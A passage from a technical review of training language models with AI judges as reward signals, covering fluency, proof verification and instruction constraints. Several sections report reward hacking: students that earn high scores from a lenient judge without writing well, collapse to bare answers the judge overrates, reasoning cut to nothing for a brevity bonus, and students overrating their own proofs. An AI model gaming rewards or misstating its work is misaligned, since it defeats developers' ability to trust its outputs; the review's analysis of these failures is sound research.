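Some of the bad prose came from how the algorithm weighted tokens. In a group of two answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 900, the original GRPO formula divides each answer's update by its length. Each answer therefore gets half the total weight, and a token in the short answer counts nine times as much as one in the long answer. With this weighting, the student drifted towards nearly empty analyses. DAPO divides by the number of tokens in the whole group, which gives the long answer 90% of the weight, and the student's writing became long-winded and repetitive. Yang and colleagues combined the two, weighting GRPO's formula 60% and DAPO's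 40%, which in this example would give the short answer 34% of the weight and the long one 66%.

With both changes, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps, and the largest student's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. The published comparisons vary the training data and the token weighting but not the fluency judge, so how much the judge contributed to the improvement is unknown.

### Scoring a small model's stories

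A filter removes bad writing but doesn't rank the acceptable passages that remain. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge's scores could improve a small model's stories. The small model used the GPT-2-small architecture and learned from the BabyLM corpus, which contains 100 million words of dialogue, books and simple encyclopedia articles. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, the largest of three Llama models that the BabyLM competition made available for this kind of training. The paper calls the judge a teacher, but it supplied only scores.

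The student continued the same fairy-tale opening every time, in at most 90 tokens. The judge scored each story from 0 to 3 for each of readability, narrative coherence and creativity. The reward was (total score / 9 + 0.4 × story length / 100) / 1.4. Training used PPO with a KL penalty.

One story scored 1 for readability, 2 for coherence and 3 for creativity, and had a length of 82. Its reward before the KL penalty was (6/9 + 0.4 × 0.82)/1.4, or 0.71. Because of the length bonus, an increase of 28 in length raised the reward about as much as one extra point from the judge.

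The researchers tried this with students trained on 20 million to 900 million words, counting repeated passes through the corpus. Each student then wrote 331,200 stories. The student first trained on 90 million words reached an average score of 2.3 out of nine, higher than the 500-million-word student had scored before reinforcement learning. This comparison is the basis for the paper's main claim that one million words of input during reinforcement learning improved storytelling as much as 410 million more words of ordinary training.

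The comparison depends on what counts as input. One million words over 331,200 stories is about three words per story, so the count seems to include the judge's three scores but not the 16-word opening. It also leaves out the 20 million words that the student wrote. The method used less text but more computation, since reinforcement learning took 20 GPU-hours per student, while ordinary training on 900 million words took less than ten.

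The table compares two baselines from the competition with the 900-million-word student before and after reinforcement learning. One baseline was trained on 1,000 million words. The other combined ordinary training with rewards for continuing stories as a larger model would, which is closer to teaching than to judging. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | 1,000M-word baseline | Similarity-reward baseline | Student before judge | Student after judge |
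|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 74.9 | 72.2 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| World knowledge (EWoK) | 51.7 | 51.9 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| Keeping track of things in a text | 31.5 | 28.1 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| Language tasks after further training (GLUE) | 52.2 | 50.4 | 53.1 | 52.5 |

The student's grammar did not improve. Its score changed by only 0.01 points on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Similarly, the judge's scores for creativity and coherence rose much more than its scores for readability, which its instructions defined mainly by the number of grammatical errors. Even the 900-million-word student rarely scored 2 points for readability. The clearest improvement was in keeping track of people and objects, which a coherent story requires.

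The student also needed some fluency before reinforcement learning began. After 20 million words of ordinary training, its stories scored close to zero, which left little to reinforce except their length, and they still scored close to zero after reinforcement learning. The researchers estimated that the minimum amount of ordinary training for feedback to be useful was somewhere between 20 and 50 million words.

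The judge that supplied the rewards also scored the stories, and no independent human readers checked the scores. The judge's instructions included "Be nice!", and its scores were generous. The 90-million-word student's best story, which received a reward of 0.71, includes the sentence "She introduced her red coat into the eyes of his safety." The 900-million-word student's best story was about how great a story was. The experiment is good evidence that the student learned to earn high scores from this judge, but weak evidence that it learned to write well.

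### Can a judge that writes badly train a fluent student?

A judge that adds little grammar of its own may not need to write fluently. This matters for languages with few speakers, where no existing assistant writes well enough to be a good teacher. Samuel and colleagues tested the idea in Norwegian Bokmål. Their student, NorMistral 11B, had already learned from a large amount of Norwegian text. They trained it briefly on 1,000 English conversations so that it would respond to requests, then used reinforcement learning on Norwegian prompts. The judge was Mistral Nemo 12B, whose Norwegian is poor. It saw a human-written English answer to each prompt and scored qualities such as correctness and safety, but not fluency.

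For comparison, they trained the same base model to imitate answers that a 72-billion-parameter system had translated into Norwegian. Five native speakers compared 300 pairs of answers for fluency. Counting ties as half a win, the student trained with the judge won 67.5% of comparisons with the translation-trained model and 91.8% with the judge itself. The speakers agreed that about a third of the pairs involving the translation-trained model were equally fluent, so that result was closer than 67.5% suggests.

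Samuel and colleagues then repeated the training with eight different judges. They measured fluency with a model trained on learners' essays and on text translated out of Norwegian and back. This model agreed with the native speakers' clear preferences 85.5% of the time. The judges' fluency scores ranged from 39.0 to 84.2, but the students' scores all fell between 92.1 and 94.2, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.067). The student trained with the least fluent judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, scored 93.1.

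The student probably kept the fluency it already had because it trained only on text it had written, never on the judge's clumsy Norwegian. A KL penalty also kept it close to its earlier behavior. Imitating translated text, by contrast, lowered fluency. When the researchers translated the 1,000 opening conversations into Norwegian, the final student scored 91.0 for fluency, compared with 94.2 when they left the conversations in English.

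All eight judges read Norwegian well, correctly answering 86% to 92% of questions about Norwegian passages. The result therefore covers judges that write a language badly, but not ones that barely understand it. The result also shows the student keeping its fluency more than gaining it. Its score rose from 87.5 to about 93 in the first 50 steps, but mainly because it stopped answering in English.

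In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) rewarded fluency directly. They collected human ratings of answers in 47 language varieties and trained Qwen3-4B to predict them. The trained model then judged answers from a student of the same size, another copy of Qwen3-4B. It compared the student's eight answers to each prompt in pairs and scored them for fluency, general tone or local tone, depending on the prompt.

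Three other language models rated the trained student between 0.78 and 1.16 points higher than the original on a five-point scale. On the prompts about fluency, the average gain was 0.89. Human raters covered ten widely used languages, and their average rating rose from 3.31 to 3.67, a gain of 0.36. For the same languages, ratings from the most conservative of the three models rose by 0.86. Human raters preferred the trained student's answer 56% of the time and the original's 35% of the time.

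This is better evidence than the fairy tales provide, because people confirmed the gain. But the human results combine fluency with the two kinds of tone, so we can't tell how much fluency alone improved. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that automated judges favour a caricature of how native speakers write, which would explain why the gains were larger when measured by those judges than by people.

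### Keeping fluency separate from the facts

A judge that rewards fluent text may also reward fluent falsehoods. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, avoid using one judge to assess both fluency and truth. Their system explains certificates, which are records a program produces to show whether a process has some property. A certificate might list the steps that take a bank transaction from an identity check to settlement.

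One small network turns the certificate into an English explanation, and another tries to reconstruct the certificate from that explanation alone. A symbolic checker, an ordinary program, compares the reconstruction with the original. If the explanation mentions a sanctions check that never took place, that check should appear in the reconstruction, and the program will detect the mismatch.

In an optional second phase, a language model such as GPT-4o scores how natural the explanation sounds, from 0 to 1. It scores only every fifth batch, and training reuses its latest signal for the batches in between. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that fluency changes slowly enough for this to make little difference. Each pass through the data has about 365 batches, so it requires 73 calls to the judge, at an estimated cost of $0.73.

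They overstate the case when they say this separation guarantees that training for fluency cannot introduce false facts. Training adds a fluency term with a weight of 0.3 to a reconstruction term with a weight of 2.0, so a large enough gain in fluency could still outweigh a small error. A gate would prevent this. The reconstructing network also made errors in 3.6% of its reconstructions, even when it received correct reference explanations.

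The system also needed examples of good writing. Without the term that kept explanations close to these examples, the first network's output drifted until the second could no longer read it, and training collapsed within one or two passes through the data. A weight of 0.1 on that term was enough to prevent this. The main result, that 90.0% of explanations contained no detected false facts, comes from training without the fluency judge, so it supports the checker but doesn't show whether the judge improves the prose.

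### When a judge damages fluency

Raj and colleagues also trained an experimental model against a judge, starting from the sibling run that had largely restored Indian-language answers. The 26-billion-parameter judge compared answers in pairs and rated their helpfulness. Separate reward terms encouraged a consistent script and discouraged repetition.

The model improved on many tests. Its score rose by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench (programming), 8.8 on MMLU-Pro (knowledge) and 4.4 on following instructions in Indian languages. It also produced fewer empty or unfinished answers on most of the tests that tracked them.

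But the model became much worse at writing in English when a task required it. On those tasks, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The model often copied the Indian-language source text instead of translating it, and its overall translation score fell by 17 points.

The script reward evidently did not prevent this, and Raj and colleagues do not isolate the cause. They had seen a similar problem before, when rewarding only Indian scripts taught the model to answer English prompts in them. They had then set aside some of the English examples already in the training data to teach the model to use whichever language the prompt called for.

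The judge's preference for conversational answers caused a different problem on tests that ask for a short phrase from a passage. Scores fell by 24 to 38 points, mostly because the model now put the phrase in a sentence. Suppose the correct answer is "Tuesday" and the model writes "The water will be off on Tuesday." Only one of its seven words matches. The usual F1 score, which combines the share of the answer that matches with the share of the correct phrase that it covers, is 0.25, while "Tuesday" alone would score 1. The longer answer is no less fluent, but the task asked for only the phrase.

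The model's private reasoning also changed, because the judge saw only the final answers. When the researchers gave a bonus for the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's scores went up. They then tried a target length, with penalties for reasoning that was longer or shorter, but this still cut the reasoning by 60% and lowered the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. They finally set a generous limit and penalised only reasoning that exceeded it.

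They also tried to protect the model's other abilities by mixing in checkable tasks. They planned for the judge to score 70% of prompts and for programs to score the other 30%, which were mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Like DAPO, the algorithm discarded any group whose answers all received the same score. It kept all the judge's groups because the judge had to rank the answers it compared. The programs marked answers only right or wrong, and the algorithm discarded 35% to 49% of their groups, which changed the planned 70:30 mix to roughly 80:20.

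Replacing the discarded groups made each step 2.27 times slower than training with the judge alone, and the researchers stopped after 30 steps. The experiment shows that the mix went wrong in practice, but it doesn't show that a true 70:30 mix would fail. The model almost always solved or almost always missed about 40% of the checkable problems, and choosing problems of medium difficulty would have kept most of the groups from being discarded.

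On-policy distillation did repair the model. The teacher was the model's own version from before the judge's training, so no stronger model was involved. At every position in the student's answers, the teacher supplied probabilities for its 64 most likely tokens. This recovered 81% of the losses across six damaged tests, and translation returned to about its earlier level, even though the training prompts contained only mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The student kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics, but its scores fell by 2.6 points for following English instructions and by 4.8 for school mathematics in Indian languages.

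## Can a judge enforce logical consistency?

Fluent text can still be illogical. A student may reach the right answer by a step that doesn't follow, or reason well and then state a conclusion that its reasoning doesn't support. When a problem has a known answer, a program can compare the student's final answer with it, but this doesn't check the reasoning. A proof may have no final answer to compare. A judge can read the reasoning, but how well it finds such errors depends heavily on what question the developers ask it.

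### Three things a judge can check

A judge can check whether each step follows from the ones before it, whether the conclusion matches the steps, or whether the answer is true. An answer can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, if the water goes off at 9:30 and the repair takes 2 hours and 45 minutes, the water returns at 12:15. An answer that miscalculates the time as 12:30 and concludes 12:30 passes the second check but fails the other two.

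| Student's derivation | Do the steps follow? | Does the conclusion match? | Is the answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 plus 2 hours is 11:45. Another 45 minutes makes 12:15. The water returns at 12:15. | No | Yes | Yes |
| 9:30 plus 2 hours is 11:30. Another 45 minutes makes 12:15. The water returns at 12:45. | Yes | No | No |
| The water goes off at 9:00. Two hours later it is 11:00. Another 45 minutes makes 11:45. The water returns at 11:45. | Yes | Yes | No |

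The derivation that ends in the correct answer has the worst arithmetic, with two mistakes that cancel out. A program that checks only the final time would reward it and neither of the other two. The derivation that starts at 9:00 misreads the starting time but makes no arithmetic errors.

A proof must also be complete. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' written proofs into the language of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Experts reviewed 137 of the written proofs and found that 41% were fully correct and 42% contained at least one wrong step. The remaining 18% had only correct steps but were incomplete, so a judge that checked only individual steps would pass them.

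### A reward from one word

Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the "continuous chain-of-thought reward", a way to judge reasoning that takes very little compute. The judge reads the question and the student's whole response, including the final answer, then answers "Is the response correct?" with only "Yes" or "No" and no written analysis. A program converts the probabilities of the two words to a score between 0 and 1, using the yes-or-no formula described earlier.

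The program also sets any score below a threshold to zero. In the school mathematics experiments, the temperature was 1 and the threshold was 0.35. For example, if the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.33, so the reward is 0. For competition problems, the temperature was 0.5 and the threshold was 0.1.

This is judging under the narrow definition, despite the word "distillation" in the paper's title, because the student receives only a number. The question combines all three checks, so a "No" could mean a bad step, a mismatched conclusion or a false answer. In the school mathematics experiments, the reasoning was a short Python program, which the judge read but did not run.

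Before training, Shen and colleagues tested several judges on pairs of student responses, one correct and one incorrect. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge scored the correct response higher. Guessing would give 50%. SVAMP, like GSM8K, is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Judge | GSM8K | SVAMP | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.0 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0 | 87.5 | Not reported |
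| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0 | 87.0 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Not reported | Not reported | 94.9 |

The known final answers to the school problems define which response is correct, so a program that only compares final answers with them scores 100%. The test therefore measures how well a judge detects wrong answers, not how well it detects invalid steps that lead to right ones.

The researchers used Qwen3-8B to judge school problems and Qwen3.5-9B to judge competition problems. The students had between 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters. The next table compares students trained on labelled problems with checkable rewards, on unlabelled problems with the judge's reward, and on both. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

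| Student and test | Checkable rewards | Judge | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica-125M, GSM8K | 30.5 | 33.1 | 35.1 |
| Galactica-125M, SVAMP | 40.1 | 44.5 | 47.0 |
| CodeGen-350M, GSM8K | 26.9 | Not reported | 31.0 |
| CodeGen-350M, SVAMP | 41.4 | Training collapsed | 41.8 |
| Galactica-6.7B, GSM8K | 69.1 | Not reported | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2024 | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2025 | 15.1 | 18.3 | 20.7 |
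| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2026 | 11.0 | 13.0 | 15.2 |

The judge helped mainly by making more questions usable. GSM8K supplied 7,356 labelled problems, while the unlabelled collection had about 385,000. When Galactica-125M trained on the GSM8K questions alone, it reached 29.2% with the judge, 30.5% with checkable rewards and 30.6% with both.

The unlabelled questions came with answers written by GPT-4, some of which were wrong. The judge never saw these answers. When a program treated them as correct, the student reached 36.0%, slightly more than the 35.1% in the table for the judge and the labelled problems together. But that combination reached 37.3% when the researchers trained with GRPO instead of PPO, and 41.7% with PPO when the unlabelled questions came from GSM-Plus, a much smaller collection that experts had reviewed. Combining the judge's reward with one from a scoring model that other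 researchers had already trained on GSM8K gave 40.7%, without any labelled problems during reinforcement learning.

A fairer comparison uses the same model as judge and as labeller. When Qwen3-8B answered each question without reasoning first, only 49% of its answers matched GPT-4's, and a student trained on them reached 28.9%. With similar compute, Qwen3-8B was more useful as a judge than as a labeller. However, judges don't always help with school mathematics. A later section covers GSM8K experiments in which accuracy did not rise.

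### Why checkable rewards still helped

Training with the judge alone sometimes collapsed. The student stopped writing programs, or returned a number with no working, and the judge scored these responses higher than programs that attempted the problem but got it wrong. This happened quickly, and accuracy fell while the reward stayed high.

Shen and colleagues found that adding labelled problems, with a program checking the answers, usually prevented this. They conclude that checkable rewards stabilise the judge's reward, while the judge helps the student with related problems outside the labelled set. The stabilising effect is clearest for CodeGen-350M on SVAMP, although the model scored only 0.4 points higher with both rewards than with checkable rewards alone.

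The evidence that mixing also raises accuracy is less consistent. The AIME results in the table use a 10% weight for the checkable reward. With a 50% weight, the student scored 11.3%, 16.9% and 11.9% on the three tests, lower than with the judge alone. With a 90% weight, it scored 15.4%, 19.1% and 14.9%. Each test has only 30 problems, and accuracy doesn't rise or fall steadily with the weight, so some of the advantage may be due to chance.

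### Checking the judge's complaints

If a judge outputs only a probability of "Yes", nobody can tell whether it noticed a real error. Reasons matter more when a model is trained to write proofs, because there is often no final answer to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to explain what is wrong with a proof, then trained a second model to check the explanation.

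They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests and had one of DeepSeek's general models write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these by a simple rule:

- **1** for a complete and rigorous proof, with every step justified.
- **0.5** for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details.
- **0** for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap.

A proof that relies on a published result must prove that result too, or it can't score 1.

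The verifier learned through GRPO to write an analysis of each proof and then score it. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score. For example, if the mathematicians gave a proof 0 and the verifier gave it 0.5, the reward was 0.5.

This reward has the same weakness as the one in ProofVerifier, where a worthless analysis could still end in the right verdict. A verifier can correctly give a bad proof a score of 0 but cite an error that isn't there. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues used those scores to train the second model, which they call a meta-verifier. It checks whether the errors listed in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score.

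The verifier's reward was then multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score supported by an invented error could earn nothing. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. Because the same meta-verifier's ratings were part of the reward, this is weaker evidence of improvement than new ratings from mathematicians would have been.

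The verifier could now act as the judge for a student that writes proofs. The student also had to assess its own proof, because earlier versions tended to call their proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. If the output had the required format, its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score.

The self-assessment score is (1 minus the absolute difference between the student's and the verifier's scores for the proof) times the meta-verifier's rating of the student's analysis. The following rewards assume that this rating is 1. A correct proof that the student scores 1 earns the full reward of 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the student scores it 0, and 0 if the student scores it 1. A proof that the verifier scores 0.5 earns 0.62 if the student also scores it 0.5, and 0.50 if the student scores it 1. The student therefore earns the most by fixing its errors,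 and if errors remain, it earns more by scoring the proof accurately than by overrating it.

As the student improved, its errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues first gave the mathematicians several of the verifier's analyses to speed up their work, and later automated the labelling. For each new proof, the verifier wrote many independent analyses, and the meta-verifier checked every complaint several times. The proof received the lowest score given by any analysis if most checks confirmed the complaints in enough of the analyses with that score. If no complaint was confirmed, the proof received a 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, automated labels replaced all human ones, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert opinion in spot checks.

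Mathematicians graded the final model's competition proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. These results also required a large search, so they don't show how much the verifier's reward contributed on its own. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

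Newer systems have done better. In July 2026, dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese company RedNote, scored a perfect 42 at the IMO, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek's reward, without the self-assessment term, to train a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Their complete system combined three versions of the model and scored 30 at the same competition, one point above the threshold for a gold medal.

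### Learning to find errors from a reference solution

The meta-verifier depended on mathematicians' ratings of written analyses, which are slow and expensive to collect. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) replaced those ratings with reference solutions. A model that can't find an error on its own can often find it when given a correct solution, because it then has to compare two solutions rather than solve the problem.

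One example is a sequence that begins with the numbers from 1 to 2020. Every later term is the average of the previous 2,020 terms, and the question asks for the whole-number part of the value that the sequence approaches. Qwen3-8B answered 1010, using the average of the starting numbers, and accepted this solution when it acted as the verifier. The correct answer is 1347, because later starting numbers enter more of the averages and so count for more. Similarly, a sequence that starts with 1 and 2, and in which each new term is the average of the previous two, continues 1.5, 1.75, 1.625 and approaches about 1.67 rather than the simple average of 1.5. After training, the verifier rejected the solution and identified the simple average as the mistake.

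The training uses two copies of the same verifier. One receives the problem and the attempted solution, and writes a verdict and a critique. The other also receives the reference solution, and computes a probability for each token of that critique. On-policy distillation trains the first copy to match those probabilities, and an additional reward encourages correct verdicts. After training, the verifier works without a reference solution. This is distillation in the narrow sense, but the teacher is the same model with more information, and only the verifier learns from it.

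Wu and Raghunathan first tested the verifier without changing Qwen3-8B, the model that wrote the solutions. The verifier either accepted a solution or returned a critique, and Qwen3-8B revised its work for up to 20 rounds. On mathematics problems that it normally solved less than 20% of the time, Qwen3-8B got 27.4% right with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On problems it had never solved in 32 attempts, it reached 5.5%. The gain on the easier set was about a third, although the researchers describe the gain in mathematics as up to a doubling.

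The gains in science were larger. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 1.5% without a verifier, 2.1% with an untrained one and 21.0% with the trained one. On the easier set, it was 11.5%, 11.4% and 42.4%. Qwen3-8B with the trained verifier also beat Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times its size, which scored 8.0% and 23.6%. The larger model had no verifier and no chance to revise, so the comparison does not control for computation.

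Other ways of training the verifier worked less well in mathematics. Rewarding only correct verdicts helped slightly, and imitating critiques written with the reference did not help. A reward from a meta-verifier had little effect, which seems to conflict with the DeepSeek result. But Wu and Raghunathan used GPT-5.2 as the meta-verifier because they had no access to DeepSeek's, and they measured whether solutions improved rather than whether critiques were accurate. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) got better results with a meta-verifier that compared each analysis with an expert's. Its verification system read every proof eight times and scored 82.1 on a measure that balances the two kinds of mistake, well above GPT-5.5's score.

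The trained verifier's critiques were useful beyond its verdicts. When the researchers always supplied the true verdict, adding an untrained verifier's critique raised final accuracy on the easier mathematics problems by 5.2 points, and the trained verifier's critique added another 3.2. Some of the trained verifier's critiques were still poor. On a problem about a slow watch, it correctly rejected the answer but marked an elapsed time of 140 hours as wrong, then calculated 140 hours itself.

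Wu and Raghunathan then used the verifier to train the student, a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving with ordinary checkable rewards. The student attempted a problem, read the verifier's critique and revised its solution. Its reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one. The student therefore learns from the verifier's words as well as a score, but training doesn't reward it for repeating them.

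The student also became better at solving problems on the first attempt, without a verifier. Its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier mathematics problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The same number of additional steps of ordinary training gave no improvement.

On both sets together, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier, and to 29.8% when the student criticised its own work instead. Practice at revising solutions therefore accounts for about four fifths of the gain. The trained verifier mattered more when the student could keep revising, with accuracy after 20 rounds at 43.3%, compared with 39.4% for self-criticism.

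### What an accepted proof establishes

A common safeguard is to have a verifier read a proof many times and accept it only if it passes every time. If the verifier has a 30% chance of finding a flaw on each reading, and the readings are independent, it will miss the flaw eight times in a row about 6% of the time. The safeguard also rejects correct proofs. One that passes 90% of single readings has only a 19% chance of passing 16 in a row.

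Moshkov and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 300 proofs, using a jury of three models from other companies to decide which were correct. Their system accepted a proof only if two versions of Nemotron each gave it full marks eight times. It accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. When they required full marks on only 14 of the 16 readings, it accepted 17.0% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 59.4% of the correct ones.

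They used this rule to search for proofs, where rejecting a correct proof only wastes time. But in training, if a student's correct proof scores 0 while another answer in the group scores higher, GRPO makes the correct proof less likely. A rule that works well for choosing a final proof may therefore be too strict for training.

Repeated readings also fail when the verifiers share a weakness. Of the 25 accepted proofs, the jury gave full marks to 23 and took one point off another for a minor formality. The last relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample showed its conclusion was false. Both versions of the model had given it full marks every time, as did a third version in eight more readings. At the IMO itself, the system's own verifiers and the outside jury both estimated a total of about 32 points, two more than the official graders awarded. The difference came entirely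 from two proofs that received one point each. Since the outside jury made the same mistake, the error rates it measured for Nemotron may be too low.

An accepted proof is therefore one in which particular models found no error. This is good evidence that the proof is valid, but not a guarantee. Each method in this section also relied on some kind of reference. The one-word judge needed some known answers to keep training stable, DeepSeek needed mathematicians' scores to train its first verifiers, and Wu and Raghunathan needed reference solutions for the verifier and known answers for the student's reward. A reference matters most when the judge can't solve the problem itself, because it may then accept a plausible false answer on every reading.

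Formal proof checkers can replace the reference in some mathematics. Once Lean accepts a formal proof, the proof is valid, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to supervise the training of verifiers that read ordinary written proofs step by step. But a person or program must first translate the written argument into Lean, and *LeanSide* treats faithful translation as a separate requirement. If the translation changes a premise, such as the time the water goes off, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

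## How can soft constraints be scored?

Everyday requests usually set several requirements at once, and an answer can meet some and miss others. Suppose a landlord asks for "a friendly notice of at most 40 words telling tenants that the water will be off on Tuesday morning. Apologise for the trouble, and don't use the word 'shutdown'." Researchers call these requirements constraints. A program can check a hard constraint, such as the word limit. Checking a soft constraint, such as the friendly tone, requires understanding what the text means.

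### Sorting an instruction into its parts

| Requirement | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 40 words | Hard | Count the words |
| No "shutdown" | Hard | Search for the word |
| Friendly tone | Soft | Ask a judge |
| An apology | Soft | Ask a judge |
| Water off on Tuesday morning | Soft | Ask a judge |

A program can't reliably check the last two by searching for "sorry" and "Tuesday". "Sorry, but these things happen" is hardly an apology, and "We regret the inconvenience" apologizes without using the word. "The water will be off until Tuesday" contains the right day but gives tenants the wrong information.

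A language model can sort the constraints by how they should be checked. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model extracts the constraints from an instruction. It writes a short program for each constraint that code can check and a question for a judge for each of the others. It also records how the constraints relate. If the landlord had asked for "an apology or a rent discount", a notice with only an apology would be fine, but averaging the two items would give it half marks. Su and colleagues use the system to check finished answers, not to train a student.

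Each question put to the judge must cover only one requirement. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) tells its judge to answer "YES" only if the text entirely meets the criterion, and to ignore everything else in the request. A warm notice of 60 words should still pass the question about tone, because the program that checks length already penalises it.

Rewarding only the hard constraints removes the need for a judge but can lower the quality of answers. For example, "Water off Tuesday" satisfies both of the landlord's hard constraints but is a poor notice. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) treats this loss of quality as a form of reward hacking. Its remedy is to adjust the program's reward according to whether the answer's probability falls in a range suited to the prompt.

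### Giving each constraint to the right checker

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) combined programs and a judge. They first tested both on picking which of two responses better followed an instruction. In some pairs the worse response broke only hard constraints, and in others only soft ones. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. QwQ-32B, unlike Qwen2.5-72B, is a reasoning model, which writes a long analysis before its verdict.

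| Checker | Hard constraints | Soft constraints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6 | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B only | 19.7 | 45.3 | 28.6 |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5 | 48.1 | 37.4 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3 | 48.1 | 58.1 |

The judge was weak at counting, with 29% accuracy on length constraints compared with 53% for code. Among soft constraints, it scored 73% on style but only 31% on content. Guessing would give 50%, so a checker presumably gets no credit when it scores both responses equally.

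For training, Peng and colleagues needed instructions with many constraints that did not contradict each other. They took existing instructions with good responses and had Llama 3.1 70B list constraints that each response already met. A plain question about solar panels could become a request for a simple, friendly and imaginative explanation of at least 160 words. A script set the length limits, because language models handle them badly. This produced about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and 77.7% of the constraints were soft.

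During training, a program gave each answer 1 if it met all the hard constraints and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B scored all the soft constraints the same way in a single call, and the reward was the average of the two scores. A notice with perfect tone that broke the length limit at 41 words would therefore earn 0.5. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which trains models to write code, instead recommends giving no credit from the judge when the program finds a fatal error. It also recommends leaving every exact rule to the program, because students pick up whatever style earns a high reward.

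The main student was TULU 3 SFT, an open model with supervised training but no reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 68.4 to 84.5 on IFEval, a benchmark of about 500 prompts with only hard constraints. The finished TULU 3 model, which its developers had trained further on about 271,000 preference pairs and with checkable rewards, scored 79.7. The student also improved on two benchmarks that include soft constraints, from 32.0 to 42.0 on CFBench and from 62.0 to 68.6 on FollowBench. The finished TULU 3 scored slightly higher on both, with 43.0 and 70.3. The new method therefore led only on the hard-constraint benchmark, although its judge was meant to score soft constraints.

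Peng and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the reward:

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.4 | 32.0 |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 84.5 | 42.0 |
| QwQ-32B for both | 81.7 | 41.0 |
| QwQ-32B for soft, hard unchecked | 76.2 | 39.0 |
| Code for hard, soft unchecked | 74.7 | 32.0 |
| Code for hard, Qwen2.5-72B for soft | 76.9 | 38.0 |

The CFBench scores are the best evidence that the judge helps, because the student didn't improve on that benchmark without it. Rewarding only soft constraints also raised the IFEval score, even though IFEval doesn't test them, so the student may have learned to attend to instructions in general. Using QwQ-32B to judge every constraint lowered the IFEval score by only 2.8 points, much less than expected from its poor accuracy on hard constraints.

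Because QwQ-32B is slow, Peng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on about 130,000 of its judgments. This distills QwQ-32B into the judge rather than the student. The student scored 80.0 on IFEval with the trained judge and 77.1 when the same small model judged without that training. On FollowBench, the student scored 68.8 with the trained judge, about the same as with QwQ-32B, and did not improve with the untrained one. On CFBench, it scored 38.0 with either small judge.

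### One question for each requirement

A single verdict on all the soft constraints gives no credit for meeting four out of five. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, developed a method called Soft-RLVR that does. (The paper's title refers to a variant in which the student judges itself, which a later section covers.)

Before training, a language model turns each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. It is instructed to write questions that are essential to a correct answer, not ones that would merely indicate a better answer. The checklist stays fixed during training. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and the judge checks each answer against one question at a time, given the prompt, and outputs only "yes" or "no". The reward is the fraction of questions that get a "yes", and GRPO uses it like any other score.

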